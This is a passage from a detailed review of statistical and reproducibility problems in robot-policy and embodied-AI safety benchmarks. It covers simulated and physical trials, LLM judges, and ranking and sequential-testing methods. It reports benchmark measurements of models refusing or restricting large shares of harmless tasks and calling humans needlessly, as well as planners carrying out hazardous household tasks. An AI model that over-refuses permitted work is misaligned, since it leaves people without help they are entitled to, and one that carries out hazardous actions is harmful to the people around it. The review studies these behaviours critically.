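| SimplerEnv | 0% | 97.9% | 19.7% |
| RoboCasa | 18.8% | 79.2% | 53.3% |
| RoboTwin 2.0 (clean scenes) | 60.4% | 95.8% | 73.7% |

The probe's LIBERO scores are somewhat inflated because Jiang and colleagues used the test results to pick the best of several checkpoints, which the benchmark allows. The final checkpoints averaged 95.1%, compared with 97.6% for the selected ones. On SimplerEnv, a pretrained text encoder processed the probe's instructions because that benchmark's training data has no fixed list of tasks, and the probe still failed completely. The LIBERO result shows only that a high score cannot prove the leading models understand language, not that they ignore it.

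The audit's second concern is statistical significance. Most papers publish only an average success rate, but a proper comparison of two policies on the same episodes requires knowing which episodes each one failed. Jiang and colleagues therefore calculated the smallest gain that could be significant and the gain above which significance is certain, whatever the individual outcomes were. Suppose the old policy succeeds in 475 of 500 episodes, spread over ten tasks. By their formulas, a gain of one or two successes is never significant, a gain of three to ten may be, depending on the unpublished outcomes, and a gain of 11 or more always is.

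About 80% of the claimed records on LIBERO and SimplerEnv were not provably significant, though some may be real improvements whose papers omit the data needed to show it. The share of provably significant records was higher on RoboCasa and RoboTwin 2.0, partly because these benchmarks have few results and therefore larger gaps between successive records.

*Creeping overfitting* occurs when researchers gradually tune their models to a narrow test. In CALVIN's usual test, the blocks always start in the same positions, although these vary during training. When Jiang and colleagues drew new positions from the training range and changed nothing else, the share of sequences in which X-VLA completed all five tasks fell from 70.9% to 45.9%. The scores of two older models, which were lower to begin with, fell by 13.5 and 6.4 points. On LIBERO, new starting states from the benchmark's own generator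 changed success rates by less than a point, so those models had not just memorised the official test cases.

The last problem, *data-source dependence*, affects only SimplerEnv. Models tested in this simulator are usually trained on data from a real robot, but the rules don't restrict training data, so a high score doesn't necessarily show that a model can generalise from real to simulated settings. Jiang and colleagues trained a separate 22-million-parameter policy for each of four tasks, using demonstrations recorded in the same simulator, close to the test positions. Together these policies succeeded in 91 of 96 episodes, compared with 92 for the much larger X-VLA.

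The overfitting test covers only a few models, because most teams had not released both their trained weights and their evaluation script.

These figures all measure task success, not safety, but the same statistical problem applies to collision rates, which are also averages over episodes. If each failure in the example above were a collision, collisions would have to fall from 25 to 14 in 500 episodes before the totals alone were enough to show an improvement.

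The other three problems could also affect a safety score, though the audit doesn't test this. If the hazards never move, as in Sootla and colleagues' simplified Safety Gym tasks, a policy could learn one safe route without learning to detect hazards. Resampling the hazard positions from the training range would expose the failure. A model trained on demonstrations recorded around the test hazards could likewise avoid those hazards but hit others.

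### Correcting a simulated estimate with real trials

Simulated and real results often correlate well when researchers average over many tasks, but predicting what happens in one particular situation is much harder. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) use a method called SureSim to correct a large number of simulated trials with a small number of real ones.

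1. Define the range of situations of interest, such as objects and starting positions, and draw a large random sample from it.
2. Build a simulated copy of every situation in the sample and run the policy in each copy.
3. Choose $n$ of the situations at random and run the policy on the real robot in those as well.
4. For each of these $n$ pairs, subtract the simulated score from the real one. The average difference estimates the simulator's bias.
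5. Add this average difference to the average of all the simulated scores.

If $Y_i$ is the real score in situation $i$, $f_i$ is the simulated score and $N$ is the number of situations tested only in simulation, the estimate is

$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{n+N}\sum_{i=1}^{n+N} f_i \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(Y_i - f_i\right).$$

Suppose a robot has collisions in 9 of 60 real trials (15%) and in 6 of 60 simulations of the same trials (10%). The simulator underestimates the collision rate by 5 percentage points. If the collision rate over all 2,000 simulations is 8%, adding those 5 points gives a corrected estimate of 13%. This is below 15% because the 60 situations chosen for real trials were harder than average in simulation.

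Badithela and colleagues calculate a confidence interval that is valid for any number of trials, provided the scores have known upper and lower limits. With unlimited simulation, the remaining uncertainty comes from the differences between real and simulated scores, $Y_i - f_i$. The method therefore helps only if these differences vary less than the real scores do. If real and simulated scores have the same spread, this requires a correlation above 0.5 between them.

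They tested the method on a real Franka arm that picked up toy kitchen items, scoring each attempt by how far the robot got. To make each real trial and its simulated counterpart more alike, they used the same random seed for both and averaged each simulated score over 20 nearby starting positions. For a policy trained on a single task, the correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.72. With 60 paired objects and 700 extra simulations, the 90% interval narrowed from 0.187 to 0.160. Getting an interval that narrow from real trials alone would have taken about a third more of them. For a larger pretrained model, the correlation was 0.59, and the method reduced the number of real trials needed by just over 20%.

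The method no longer did better than real trials alone when one of the larger model's four starting positions was removed. That position was difficult both in simulation and in reality, and without it the correlation fell to about −0.05. The simulator had correctly separated the hard position from the three easy ones, but it could not predict the variation among the easy ones.

The guarantee also assumes that all situations come from the same distribution. In these experiments, the extra simulated objects came from an online collection, which the researchers filtered to resemble the 120 real ones. If the two sets differ in difficulty, the correction may be wrong, and the interval won't reflect that error.

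Badithela and colleagues measured task performance, but the formula works equally well for a collision rate. Rare collisions are difficult because a limited number of trials may not include any. If 60 real trials and their simulated copies all end without a collision, the estimated bias is zero and the corrected rate equals the simulator's rate. By the bound for trials without failures, the simulator could still miss a real collision in almost one situation in twenty.

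## Safety tests of robots driven by language and vision models

Many newer robots take instructions in ordinary language. A large pretrained model receives camera images and a request, then chooses the robot's next steps. To test the model's safety, researchers give it a household or factory scene and an instruction, then score whether it avoids or refuses a hazardous action. They usually test a finished model instead of training a new one, so training seeds matter less. Results vary mainly with the wording of the request, the version of the model and the scoring method.

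### Three benchmarks and their scoring

*SafeAgentBench* (Yin, Pang and colleagues, 2024) contains the 750 household tasks mentioned at the start. Three hundred are hazardous tasks, such as microwaving an egg, and each is paired with a safe version, such as microwaving a potato. Another 100 hazards come in four wordings each, and 50 longer tasks have a safety requirement, such as turning off the stove within two steps. The main experiment tested eight planning programs, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4, and none refused more than 10% of the 300 hazardous tasks.

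The benchmark also measures how often a program carries out the hazard, both by checking the final state of the objects in the simulator and by having GPT-4 judge the written plan. A program called Lota-Bench carried out 60% of the hazards according to the simulator but 38% according to GPT-4. For another program, MLDT, the figures were 54% and 69%, so which program looks more dangerous depends on the method. Part of the gap arises because the simulator cannot represent some outcomes, such as a wet surface. The paper's abstract gives the 69% as a success rate on safe tasks, but its results table lists it under hazardous ones.

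*IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model deals with hazards at the right moment. Its 161 simulated household scenarios contain 388 risks. If a robot puts an apple on a dirty plate and then wipes the plate, the benchmark counts a violation even though the final scene looks clean. The main score is the share of tasks that a model completes while meeting every triggered safety condition. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 42.5%. OpenAI's GPT-4o completed 81.3% of the tasks but only 33.8% safely.

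Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark uses questions instead of a simulator. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) generated many of the questions from hospital injury reports and edited photographs. One question is whether it is undesirable for a school custodian who has just mopped a hallway to leave without putting up a warning sign. The test set has 2,273 instructions and 1,140 human labels. The highest agreement with human judgement was 84.3%, from a model with a written list of safety rules in its prompt.

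### Scores in late 2026

The models in those tests are now old. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 more recent ones on 1,092 tasks with a single image and 540 with a sequence of images. The single-image tasks share only 351 images, most of which are used with several instructions. A model has to choose the right type of response: proceed, refuse, ask a question or proceed with safeguards. In the image-sequence tasks, it can also recover from a failure or call a human. It must then identify the risk and propose a workable next step. An answer counts as correct only if every applicable part is right.

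Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest scores, 56.1% on single images and 61.5% on sequences. It never simply went ahead with any of the 278 harmful single-image requests, though by the bound for trials without failures, its true rate of doing so could still be as high as about 1%. It also refused, questioned or restricted 49.2% of the harmless tasks. Leading models therefore seem far more cautious than the GPT-4 programs of 2024, but the two benchmarks have different tasks and rules, so the difference between their scores does not measure the change.

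Other 2026 benchmarks cover narrower questions. *HomeSafe-Bench* (2026) tests the detection of unsafe actions in homes, and *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) measures the gap between completing a task and completing it safely.

### How the prompt changes the score

Lu and colleagues gave each model the same tasks with three kinds of safety reminder. The table shows the share of tasks completed safely.

| Model | General reminder | Told to identify risks first | Told the exact safety conditions |
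|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.5% | 52.5% | 58.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 38.8% | 33.8% | 66.3% |
| GPT-4o | 33.8% | 33.8% | 67.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33.8% | 40.0% | 65.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 22.5% | 13.8% | 15.0% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro ranks first with the general reminder and fourth with the exact conditions. The last column is effectively a different test, because its prompt reveals the hazards. The first two columns are closer to a change in wording alone, but the effect still ranged from a gain of 10 points to a loss of nearly 9. GPT-4o's safe completions stayed level, but its overall completions fell from 81.3% to 53.8%.

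The wording of a hazard can also affect how often a program refuses. In one of Yin and colleagues' examples, the most concrete instruction is to pour wine on a lit candle, and the most abstract is to create "a hazardous situation involving fire". Across the 100 hazards, LLM-Planner refused 10% of the most concrete instructions and 63% of the most abstract. Four of the eight programs never refused at any level of abstraction.

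In ASIMOV, the safety rules are part of the prompt. When Sermanet and colleagues automatically amended one set of rules, agreement with human judgement rose from 68.7% to 80.6%. In IS-Bench, drawing boxes around the visible objects raised the share of risks that Gemini 2.5 Pro identified before planning from 47.8% to 65.7%. To reproduce these results, a second team therefore needs the complete input, including images and any worked examples, not just a description of the prompt.

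### When the model changes or disappears

Many of the highest-scoring models run on the provider's computers. If the provider updates or withdraws one, nobody outside the company can repeat the test. Models whose weights anyone can download don't have this problem, as long as somebody keeps a copy.

Benchmarks give some idea of how results change when a team can't get the original model and has to substitute another. Yin and colleagues ran their planning programs on GPT-4 and three other language models. ReAct, the most cautious program with GPT-4, refused none of the detailed hazardous tasks with the other three. MLDT refused 15% of the abstractly worded hazardous tasks with GPT-4, 36% with Llama 3 8B and 1% with DeepSeek-V2.5. The programs generally refused few detailed hazardous tasks with all four models, but the refusal rates of individual programs varied from model to model.

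Switching to a newer model from the same company can also change the results. On the image sequences in *EmbodiSafety*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 60.9% and its later GPT-6 Astra scored 57.2%. GPT-5.5 failed to call a human in 35.8% of the cases that needed one, compared with 9.4% for GPT-6 Astra. But GPT-6 Astra was worse at recognising tasks that needed safeguards, with an error rate of 29.6% compared with 15.4% for GPT-5.5. Because this is a deliberate replacement of one model with another, the differences probably overstate the effect of a small update. Measuring that effect would require putting the same questions to the same hosted model months apart.

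Hosted models also sometimes return nothing. Cui and colleagues counted empty or failed responses as wrong, including five from Claude Opus 5.5 and three from GPT-5.5 on the image sequences. Claude's lead over GPT-5.5 on those sequences was 0.6 percentage points, or about three tasks. If either company's servers had failed less often, the gap could have been noticeably different.

### Random answers and small test sets

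Language models normally choose each word partly at random, so the same question can get a safe answer one time and an unsafe one the next. Yin and colleagues set the *temperature*, which controls this randomness, to zero. Cui and colleagues left hosted models at their default settings.

The size of a benchmark limits how much random answers can move its score. Suppose a model passes task $i$ with probability $p_i$ and its answers to the $N$ tasks are independent. If $\bar{p}$ is the average of these probabilities, the standard deviation of the score between repeated runs is

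$$\frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i(1-p_i)} \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})}{N}}.$$

For Claude Opus 5.5 on the 1,092 single-image tasks, the limit is 1.5 percentage points. The actual figure is probably lower, because a model will get the same result on many tasks every time.

The limit is higher for IS-Bench, and the hosted models may not have faced all 161 scenarios. Their completion rates and safe completion rates are all multiples of 1.25% after rounding, as a test on 80 scenarios would produce. Most of the rates for downloadable models fit 161 scenarios instead. If the hosted models faced only 80, random variation in Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers could give its score a standard deviation of up to 5.5 points. Its lead over GPT-4o with the general reminder would be seven scenarios. The 95% interval for its 42.5% score, including uncertainty from the choice of scenarios, would run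 from about 32% to 53%.

### Another model as the judge

A simulator can check whether a stove is off, but it can't easily assess whether a written explanation identifies the right danger, so researchers often use another language model for that. Yin and colleagues compared GPT-4's judgments with 1,008 human ratings and found 90% to 92% agreement, depending on the type of task. That is high enough to distinguish a program that carries out 69% of hazardous tasks from one that carries out 9%, but not to rank two programs a few points apart.

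A judge's rate of agreement with experts doesn't show whether it is too lenient or too strict. Cui and colleagues report enough detail to work this out for their judge, GPT-5. On 300 single-image responses, it agreed with a consensus of two experts 93.7% of the time. It passed about 7 responses that the experts had failed and failed about 12 that they had passed. These errors mostly cancelled out, so the total number of passes was only about five too low. Other judges were less reliable, and the weakest of the five candidates, Qwen3.8-Flash, passed 12.2% of the responses that the experts had failed, compared with 4.5% for GPT-5.

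Cui and colleagues then kept the answers of five models fixed and had two other judges score them again. Scores moved by about one point on average and never by more than 1.5. Claude Opus 5.5 stayed first among the five, although one judge reordered three models whose original scores were within 1.9 points of each other. The benchmark's design helps limit the judge's influence, because a model must first choose the correct type of response, which a program can check.

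An effect of this size is too small to matter for most comparisons, but it could change the closest one. Claude Opus 5.5 beat GPT-6 Astra by 0.3 points on single images, or about three tasks out of 1,092. GPT-6 Astra was not among the five models whose answers were marked again, so a different judge might have put it first.

### Test questions in the training data

If a model has trained on a benchmark's questions, a high score may reflect memorization. Training on similar questions can also raise a score substantially. Cui and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on about 40,000 examples that shared no videos or scenarios with the test. On single images, its accuracy at choosing the type of response rose from 45.5% to 79.0%, compared with 72.6% for Claude Opus 5.5.

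The model's behaviour did not improve to match. On the image sequences, it restricted 71.9% of the harmless tasks, up from 47.4%, and called a human in 55.6% of the cases where the robot could have recovered by itself, up from 7.1%. The examples taught the model something useful about hazards, since it stopped going ahead with harmful requests, but they also made it a worse assistant, which the main score only partly reflects.

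Google DeepMind released the ASIMOV test with about 2.9 million generated instructions for training. According to *Gemini Robotics* (2025), the company trained its Gemini Robotics-ER models on questions of this type. These models scored about the same as Gemini 2.0 Flash, the general-purpose model in the comparison, so there is no sign that the training gave them a large advantage. The company has since released ASIMOV-2.0, which *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) describes as "continuously evolving". New questions make memorisation less useful, but a score is hard to interpret unless the version of the test is reported with it.

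A model can also get many answers right without seeing the scene. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 50.3% on the single images in *EmbodiSafety*, and 32.3% when Cui and colleagues removed the images and left only the instructions. Jiang and colleagues found a similar shortcut in manipulation benchmarks. Some of the text-only success is legitimate, since a request to hurt someone is wrong whatever the scene shows. But the result means that a leak of the text alone could inflate a score.

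### What makes these tests easy to repeat

Despite these problems, these tests are among the easiest in embodied AI to rerun, because they take place in simulation and need no physical robot or real hazards. Yin and colleagues ran most of their experiments on ordinary processors and used one consumer graphics card for the downloadable language models. They also printed the prompts for the planner and the judge. Lu and colleagues found that their simulator loaded scenes with some randomness, so they saved fixed scene files for everyone to use. Their main score needs no judge, because the simulator checks each safety condition.

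If a team publishes its model's answers, others can rescore them even after the provider has withdrawn the model. The rescoring in *EmbodiSafety* separated the effect of the judge from the effect of random variation in the model's answers, which a complete rerun would have mixed together. Released answers would also settle smaller questions, such as how many scenarios the hosted models were tested on in IS-Bench.

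These tests cover decisions, not movement. A robot can choose a sensible plan and still knock over a pan while carrying it out.

### SafeVLA in a rival team's comparison

A *vision-language-action model* turns camera images and an instruction directly into robot movements, so researchers can count its collisions and other violations in simulation. In *SafeVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained such a model with safe reinforcement learning, using the constrained Markov decision process described at the start with a Lagrangian penalty on unsafe behaviour. According to Paper Notes' summary of *SafeVLA*, the main result was an 83.58% reduction in safety cost on mobile manipulation tasks, with task performance up by 3.85%.

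Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, retrained SafeVLA as a baseline for their method. Two of their five tasks, navigation and fetching, come from SafeVLA's benchmark, Safety-CHORES. The table shows average safety cost per episode over 200 episodes.

| Task | No safety training | SafeVLA | Reduction with SafeVLA | ShieldVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-CHORES navigation | 13.2 | 1.82 | 86% | 1.44 |
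| Safety-CHORES fetching | 14.1 | 8.98 | 36% | 5.50 |
| TurtleBot navigation | 22.2 | 14.6 | 34% | 6.90 |
| Franka arm reaching | 45.0 | 13.4 | 70% | 3.50 |
| Simple simulated car | 45.7 | 2.66 | 94% | 1.30 |

SafeVLA reduced safety cost on all five tasks, which supports the claim that constrained training makes these models safer. It also raised the share of episodes that reached the goal without any violation, from 45% to 59% on Safety-CHORES navigation and from 15% to 34% on fetching. The size of the cost reduction was much less consistent, close to the original headline figure on navigation but less than half of it on fetching. The original figure may be based on a different baseline or mix of tasks, so this difference is not a clear failure to reproduce it.

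Tayal and Nambi had an interest in beating SafeVLA, but they copied its training recipe on the two Safety-CHORES tasks and gave every method the same amount of training. They report results from three training seeds for ShieldVLA but only single values for SafeVLA. On Safety-CHORES navigation, ShieldVLA's cost was 1.44 ± 0.23 and SafeVLA's was 1.82, but with only one value for SafeVLA, the comparison can't establish that ShieldVLA is safer there. The evidence is stronger on the Franka arm, where the difference was much larger.

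The ShieldVLA paper's main claim is that ShieldVLA reduces cost by 57% on average compared with SafeVLA. Averaging the five percentage reductions from the published costs gives 47%, while comparing the total costs gives 55%. ShieldVLA still has the lower cost, but a team trying to reproduce the 57% figure would not know which calculation to use.

Tayal and Nambi also changed the colours of the simulated scenes after training. SafeVLA's cost rose from 1.82 to 3.42 on Safety-CHORES navigation and from 8.98 to 15.1 on fetching. ShieldVLA's cost fell slightly on navigation and rose only from 5.50 to 6.20 on fetching. *VLSA* (2025) criticises the kind of training SafeVLA uses because nothing enforces a safety limit while the robot is running. SafeVLA's higher costs fit that criticism, but ShieldVLA also lacks such enforcement and its costs changed much less.

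## Repeating tests on physical robots

A simulated test can begin every episode from the same state, but a test on a physical robot never repeats exactly. The light changes between sessions, objects wear out and cameras shift, so a policy can get a different score even when its code is unchanged. Robot studies rarely report how large this effect is. Two studies from 2026 give some idea, though both used small table-top arms and measured task completion rather than safety.

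### What changes between two tests

In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, Cowling (2026) trained four kinds of policy to control an SO-101, a robot arm whose parts cost a few hundred dollars. The task was to put a green felt ball in a basket and ignore two red ones. All four kinds learn by imitating recordings of a person steering the arm. ACT and Diffusion Policy learned the task from scratch, while SmolVLA and π0.5 are vision-language-action models that had already been trained on data from other robots. Each policy learned from 12, 25, 50, 100 or 200 recordings, and Cowling tested the resulting checkpoints in 1,340 scored trials over 17 days.

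Lighting affected the comparison between policies. Cowling ran five SmolVLA checkpoints and five early versions of Diffusion Policy for ten trials each in dim light, then again in light about as bright as in the training recordings. In dim light, SmolVLA was the clear winner, with 15 successes in 50 trials to Diffusion Policy's 2, but in bright light the two looked about equal, with 10 and 8. The change in either policy's success rate could be chance. However, Diffusion Policy's arm moved in only 2 of 50 trials in dim light and in 16 of 50 in bright light, an increase too large to be chance.

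The position of the objects matters too. Cowling used the same ten layouts throughout, and π0.5 succeeded in 17 of 20 trials on its easiest layout and 6 of 20 on its hardest. In *ArmnetBench v0.1* (2026), a larger comparison of policies on the same type of arm, operators placed the objects by hand within a set range. They did not record the positions, so nobody can check whether one policy happened to get easier ones than another.

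Wear and small shifts in equipment are harder to control. During the *ArmnetBench* tests, a carton and some velcro wore down, which may have changed the difficulty of the tasks that used them. One camera was misaligned and another was slightly blurry for six of the seven policies, so the seventh, MolmoAct 2, had better images.

The operator introduces variation as well. *ArmnetBench* set no fixed time limit, so a patient operator could turn a failure into a success by waiting longer. Cowling set a 30-second limit, but the person scoring the trials knew which policy was running. Cowling later checked all 1,340 scores against the video and joint recordings and changed 27, which reduced the number of successes from 473 to 463. The arm had never moved in four of the trials originally marked as successes.

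### The same policy, tested twice

Cowling tested ten checkpoints more than once on the same ten layouts, which shows how much the same policy's score can vary.

| Policy | Recordings used in training | Successes out of 10, in order of testing |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 12 | 4, 5 |
| π0.5 | 25 | 4, 8 |
| π0.5 | 50 | 9, 6 |
| π0.5 | 100 | 6, 8 |
| π0.5 | 200 | 8, 7 |
| Diffusion Policy, seed 1 | 50 | 4, 7, 8 |
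| Diffusion Policy, seed 3 | 50 | 3, 3 |
| Diffusion Policy, seed 3 | 100 | 0, 0 |
| Diffusion Policy, seed 3 | 200 | 7, 2 |
| Diffusion Policy, early version | 100 | 0, 0 |

The largest change was in a Diffusion Policy checkpoint that succeeded in 7 of 10 trials and, six days later, in 2 of 10. If its true success rate was 45% on both days, a gap of five or more would occur about 4% of the time. Fisher's exact test, which doesn't assume a known rate, gives a p-value of about 0.07. However, this was the largest of 12 gaps (three of which come from one checkpoint that was tested three times), and chance alone would produce at least one gap of that size in roughly a quarter of such sets. The result therefore does not show that the robot or the room had changed. Cowling points out that two sets of ten trials have to differ by about six successes before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

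Something besides chance may have affected the results, but twelve overlapping pairs of tests are too few to be sure. Two tests of the same checkpoint differed by an average of 2.0 successes, whereas independent draws at the observed rates would differ by about 1.4. Yet individual layouts changed outcome in 40 of 120 cases, slightly fewer than the 44 expected from independent draws. The changes within a session therefore tended to go in the same direction, as they would if the light or the equipment had affected the whole session.

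Collision counts would vary just as much. If a policy collides in 20% of trials, a session of ten trials has an 11% chance of no collisions and a 12% chance of four or more. A team that saw the first result and then the second could wrongly conclude that the robot had become dangerous.

With 100 recordings, Diffusion Policy scored 6 out of 10 with one training seed and 0 out of 10 with another. The second checkpoint scored 0 again when retested, so the gap probably came from training rather than from unfavorable conditions on the day of the first test. A single test of each checkpoint could not have distinguished between these explanations.

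### Seven policies on a small fleet of arms

*ArmnetBench v0.1* tries to reduce the cost of each trial by running several cheap arms at once. One operator supervised three workspaces and spent about ten seconds resetting and scoring each trial. The benchmark has 12 tasks, such as stacking blocks, folding a tea towel and inserting a candle in a lantern. The team trained seven policies on the same 50 demonstrations per task and aimed for 30 trials of each policy on each task. They discarded two trials because of incorrect resets, leaving 2,518.

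π0.5 came first, with clean successes in 47.6% of trials, and SmolVLA came last with 15.0%. With 30 trials, the margin of error for one policy on one task is up to about 18 percentage points either way, so the overall averages are more reliable than the individual task results.

The paper grades its own reproducibility at three levels:

- *Software*: strong. The team released the exact checkpoints and the software containers that run them.
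- *The scene within a cell*: moderate. Rigid mounts and recorded settings fix most of the camera geometry, but the light varies.
- *Agreement between cells*: unknown. Each task ran on one cell only, so no policy faced the same task on two.

The third level matters most to another laboratory, because that laboratory will use a different robot cell. All three cells also stood in one room, so even a comparison between them would be weak evidence of how results change in a different building with different operators.

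Cowling's study allows a rough comparison between teams because it used the same arm design and four of the same policies as *ArmnetBench*. With 50 demonstrations, π0.5 came first in both studies. SmolVLA was second of the four in Cowling's test, with 53%, and last in *ArmnetBench*. The tasks and training settings differed, so the results don't contradict each other. Cowling also found that ACT scored higher than π0.5 with 100 or more demonstrations, although chance could explain that lead. A ranking from either study may hold only for one task and one amount of training data.

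### Releasing every trial, including the failures

*Rollout then Recycle* (Selvaraj, Uttini and Kuosmanen, November 2026) released 3,718 recorded episodes from the *ArmnetBench* evaluation, about 26 hours in total. Each episode includes three camera views, joint positions, actions and the operator's verdict. Failures make up 73% of the policy trials. Most robot datasets consist mainly of successful demonstrations, so this is an unusually complete record of what went wrong.

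The number 3,118 appears in both papers with different meanings. In July it was the total of 2,518 benchmark trials and 600 human demonstrations. In November it is the total of the same 2,518 trials and 600 policy trials from outside the benchmark. The release's metadata doesn't mark which trials belong to the benchmark, so other researchers cannot rebuild the published leaderboard exactly.

The extra trials include second sessions for ACT on four tasks and SmolVLA on five. These apparently used the same checkpoints as the first sessions, since the metadata does not distinguish between them. The published totals still allow a rough comparison. On three tasks (folding the towel, inserting a tool and putting eye drops on a shelf), the trial counts imply that both policies had a full second session of 30 trials. The two policies had 19 clean successes in 180 trials on these tasks in the benchmark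 sessions. Subtracting all the benchmark's successes from the totals in the release leaves at most 6 successes in the 180 repeat trials.

A gap that large would occur by chance only about 1% of the time. Some of the drop may come from stricter grading, because 17 of the extra trials completed the task but were graded "suboptimal". Neither paper explains why one session counted towards the leaderboard and the other did not. The choice could have affected the ranking, because ACT finished ahead of MolmoAct 2 by a single success, 69 to 68 out of 360.

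Armnet, the group that runs the fleet, also offers a public test that removes some of the human variation. Anyone can submit a policy and watch it attempt 20 trials on a real two-armed cell, in which it must press a green button and then a yellow one. The button box scores each attempt automatically and the buttons spring back, so nobody has to judge the result or reset the scene. A researcher could run the same checkpoint there every week and measure how far the score drifts. A task that resets itself has to be simple, though, and pressing buttons reveals little about hazards.

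### From blind comparisons to a ranking

Earlier researchers tried to compare robots across laboratories by making the conditions identical. Some published detailed manuals so that other laboratories could rebuild the same set-up, while others gave remote access to a central robot or brought everyone together for a contest. These approaches restricted the tests to a few tasks. In *RoboArena*, Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) instead let evaluators at seven universities choose their own tasks and scenes.

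All the universities used the same type of robot, a Franka arm in a standard configuration called DROID. A comparison works as follows:

1. A central server picks two policies at random and does not tell the evaluator which they are.
2. The evaluator arranges a scene and writes an instruction.
3. Both policies attempt the task one after the other, from closely matched starting positions.
4. The evaluator gives each attempt a progress score from 0 to 100, says which policy was better and explains why.

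Both policies run under the same light, on the same table and with the same operator, so differences between laboratories mostly cancel out. Blinding prevents evaluators from favouring a particular policy. Cowling's comparison of ACT and π0.5 had neither protection. The two policies ran on different days, and π0.5 ran in dimmer light.

To turn the preferences into a ranking, a standard tool called the Bradley-Terry model gives every policy an ability score $\theta$. The probability that an evaluator prefers policy A to policy B is

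$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(\theta_A - \theta_B), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

A computer then searches for the scores that best fit all the recorded preferences. Suppose evaluators prefer A to B in 75% of comparisons, and B to C in 75%. Each 75% preference corresponds to a difference of about 1.1 in $\theta$, so A's score is about 2.2 above C's. The model predicts that evaluators will prefer A to C about 90% of the time, even if nobody has compared them directly.

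The basic model assumes that all comparisons take place under the same conditions, which is untrue when evaluators choose their own tasks. Atreya and colleagues therefore sort the comparisons statistically into groups of tasks and use

$$P(A \succ B) = \sum_{t} \nu_t\; \sigma(\theta_A + \psi_{A,t} - \tau_t)\,\big[1 - \sigma(\theta_B + \psi_{B,t} - \tau_t)\big].$$

Here $\nu_t$ is the share of comparisons in group $t$, $\tau_t$ is the difficulty of the group, and $\psi_{A,t}$ allows for policy A being better or worse at those tasks than in general. The first factor behaves like the chance that A does well, and the second like the chance that B does not. On a task where A does well 80% of the time and B 50%, A wins 40% of comparisons and B wins 10%. On a much harder task, where their rates are 17% and 5%, A wins 16% and B wins 4%. A still wins about four times as often as B, but most comparisons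 now show no difference between the two policies, so testing on a hard task gives less evidence about which is better.

Atreya and colleagues collected 612 blind comparisons, each between two of seven policies. To produce a reference ranking, they also had evaluators run the other five policies on each task, for 4,284 trials in total, and ranked all seven by average progress. The ranking from the blind comparisons was much closer to this reference than the ranking from a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks and 44 trials per policy. About 100 comparisons were enough for a good ranking.

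This result makes the method look slightly better than it is, because the reference came from the same tasks and evaluators as the comparisons, while the conventional test used different ones. The researchers also didn't repeat the whole study with new evaluators, so the result doesn't directly show that a second network of laboratories would produce the same ranking. Later data could help test this. RoboArena's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, lists a release labelled 02-03-2026.

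A ranking also shows only whether one policy is better than another, not how often either one fails, so the policy ranked safest of seven could still be too dangerous to use.

A project called RoboColosseum plans to share physical testing on a larger scale. According to O’Shei (2026), in *Real robot evaluations need open failure logs*, who relays a post by Hugging Face, it will provide more than 100 robots in 140 environments, with 10,000 hours of evaluation time. The organisers intend to publish every trial, including the failures. (The similarly named RoboColiseum, described in 机器之心's *具身智能仿真「竞技场」RoboColiseum来了* (2026), is a simulated platform.)

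That much robot time would make some safety measurements practical for the first time. Cowling allowed 50 seconds per trial, including the reset. At that pace, 3,000 trials would take about 42 robot-hours, and if none failed, they would bound the failure rate at 0.1%. The project can produce such evidence only if someone labels the trials for collisions as well as success.

### Stopping a test early

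Physical trials are slow, so teams want to stop as soon as the answer is clear, but doing this informally can produce false positives. A team that checks an ordinary 5% significance test at ten evenly spaced points and stops at the first significant result will find a difference between two equal policies about 19% of the time. Cowling stopped testing one version of π0.5 early because it was obviously failing. Stopping early caused no problem in this case because that version succeeded in 4 of 110 trials, while its replacement succeeded in 130 of 200.

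A sequential test sets its stopping rule in advance so that checking the results repeatedly doesn't raise the error rate. Snyder and colleagues designed one for comparing two robot policies in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025). The oldest version, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, is simpler and suits a safety question.

Suppose a team wants to know whether a policy collides in an acceptable 5% of trials or an unacceptable 20%. The team keeps a running ratio that starts at 1 and measures how many times more likely the results so far are at the 5% rate than at the 20% rate.

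- A trial without a collision multiplies the ratio by $0.95/0.80 \approx 1.19$.
- A trial with a collision divides it by $0.20/0.05 = 4$.
- The team accepts the policy when the ratio reaches 19 and rejects it when the ratio falls to 1/19. These limits keep both kinds of error at about 5%.

If there are no collisions, the team can stop after 18 trials. One collision raises this to 27, and two raise it to 36. Three collisions in the first ten trials are enough to reject the policy. A test with a fixed number of trials and the same error rates would need 50. The sequential test needs around 30 trials on average if the true collision rate is 5%, and around 20 if it is 20%. It saves the most trials when a policy is clearly dangerous, which is also when extra trials do the most damage.

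Eighteen trials without a collision are stronger evidence for a collision rate of 5% than for one of 20%, but they are still compatible with a rate of about 15%. The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and the failure rate is constant. If a gripper wears out or the light fades during the session, the early trials no longer represent the later ones, and a test that stops early may miss the change.

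### How much of this measured safety

Cowling's is the only one of these physical tests to report collisions. It classes 127 of the 1,340 trials as collision failures, but in 79 of them the arm merely knocked the ball out of play. In the other 48 (3.6% of all trials), the arm hit the basket, the table or a camera.

Even this rate is a poor estimate of how often the arm hits things, because it includes 282 trials in which the arm never started. Among trials in which it moved, the rate was 4.5%. The true rate could be higher, because each trial has only one label, and a trial in which the arm scraped the table and then delivered the ball counts as a success. Nobody measured how hard the arm hit anything.

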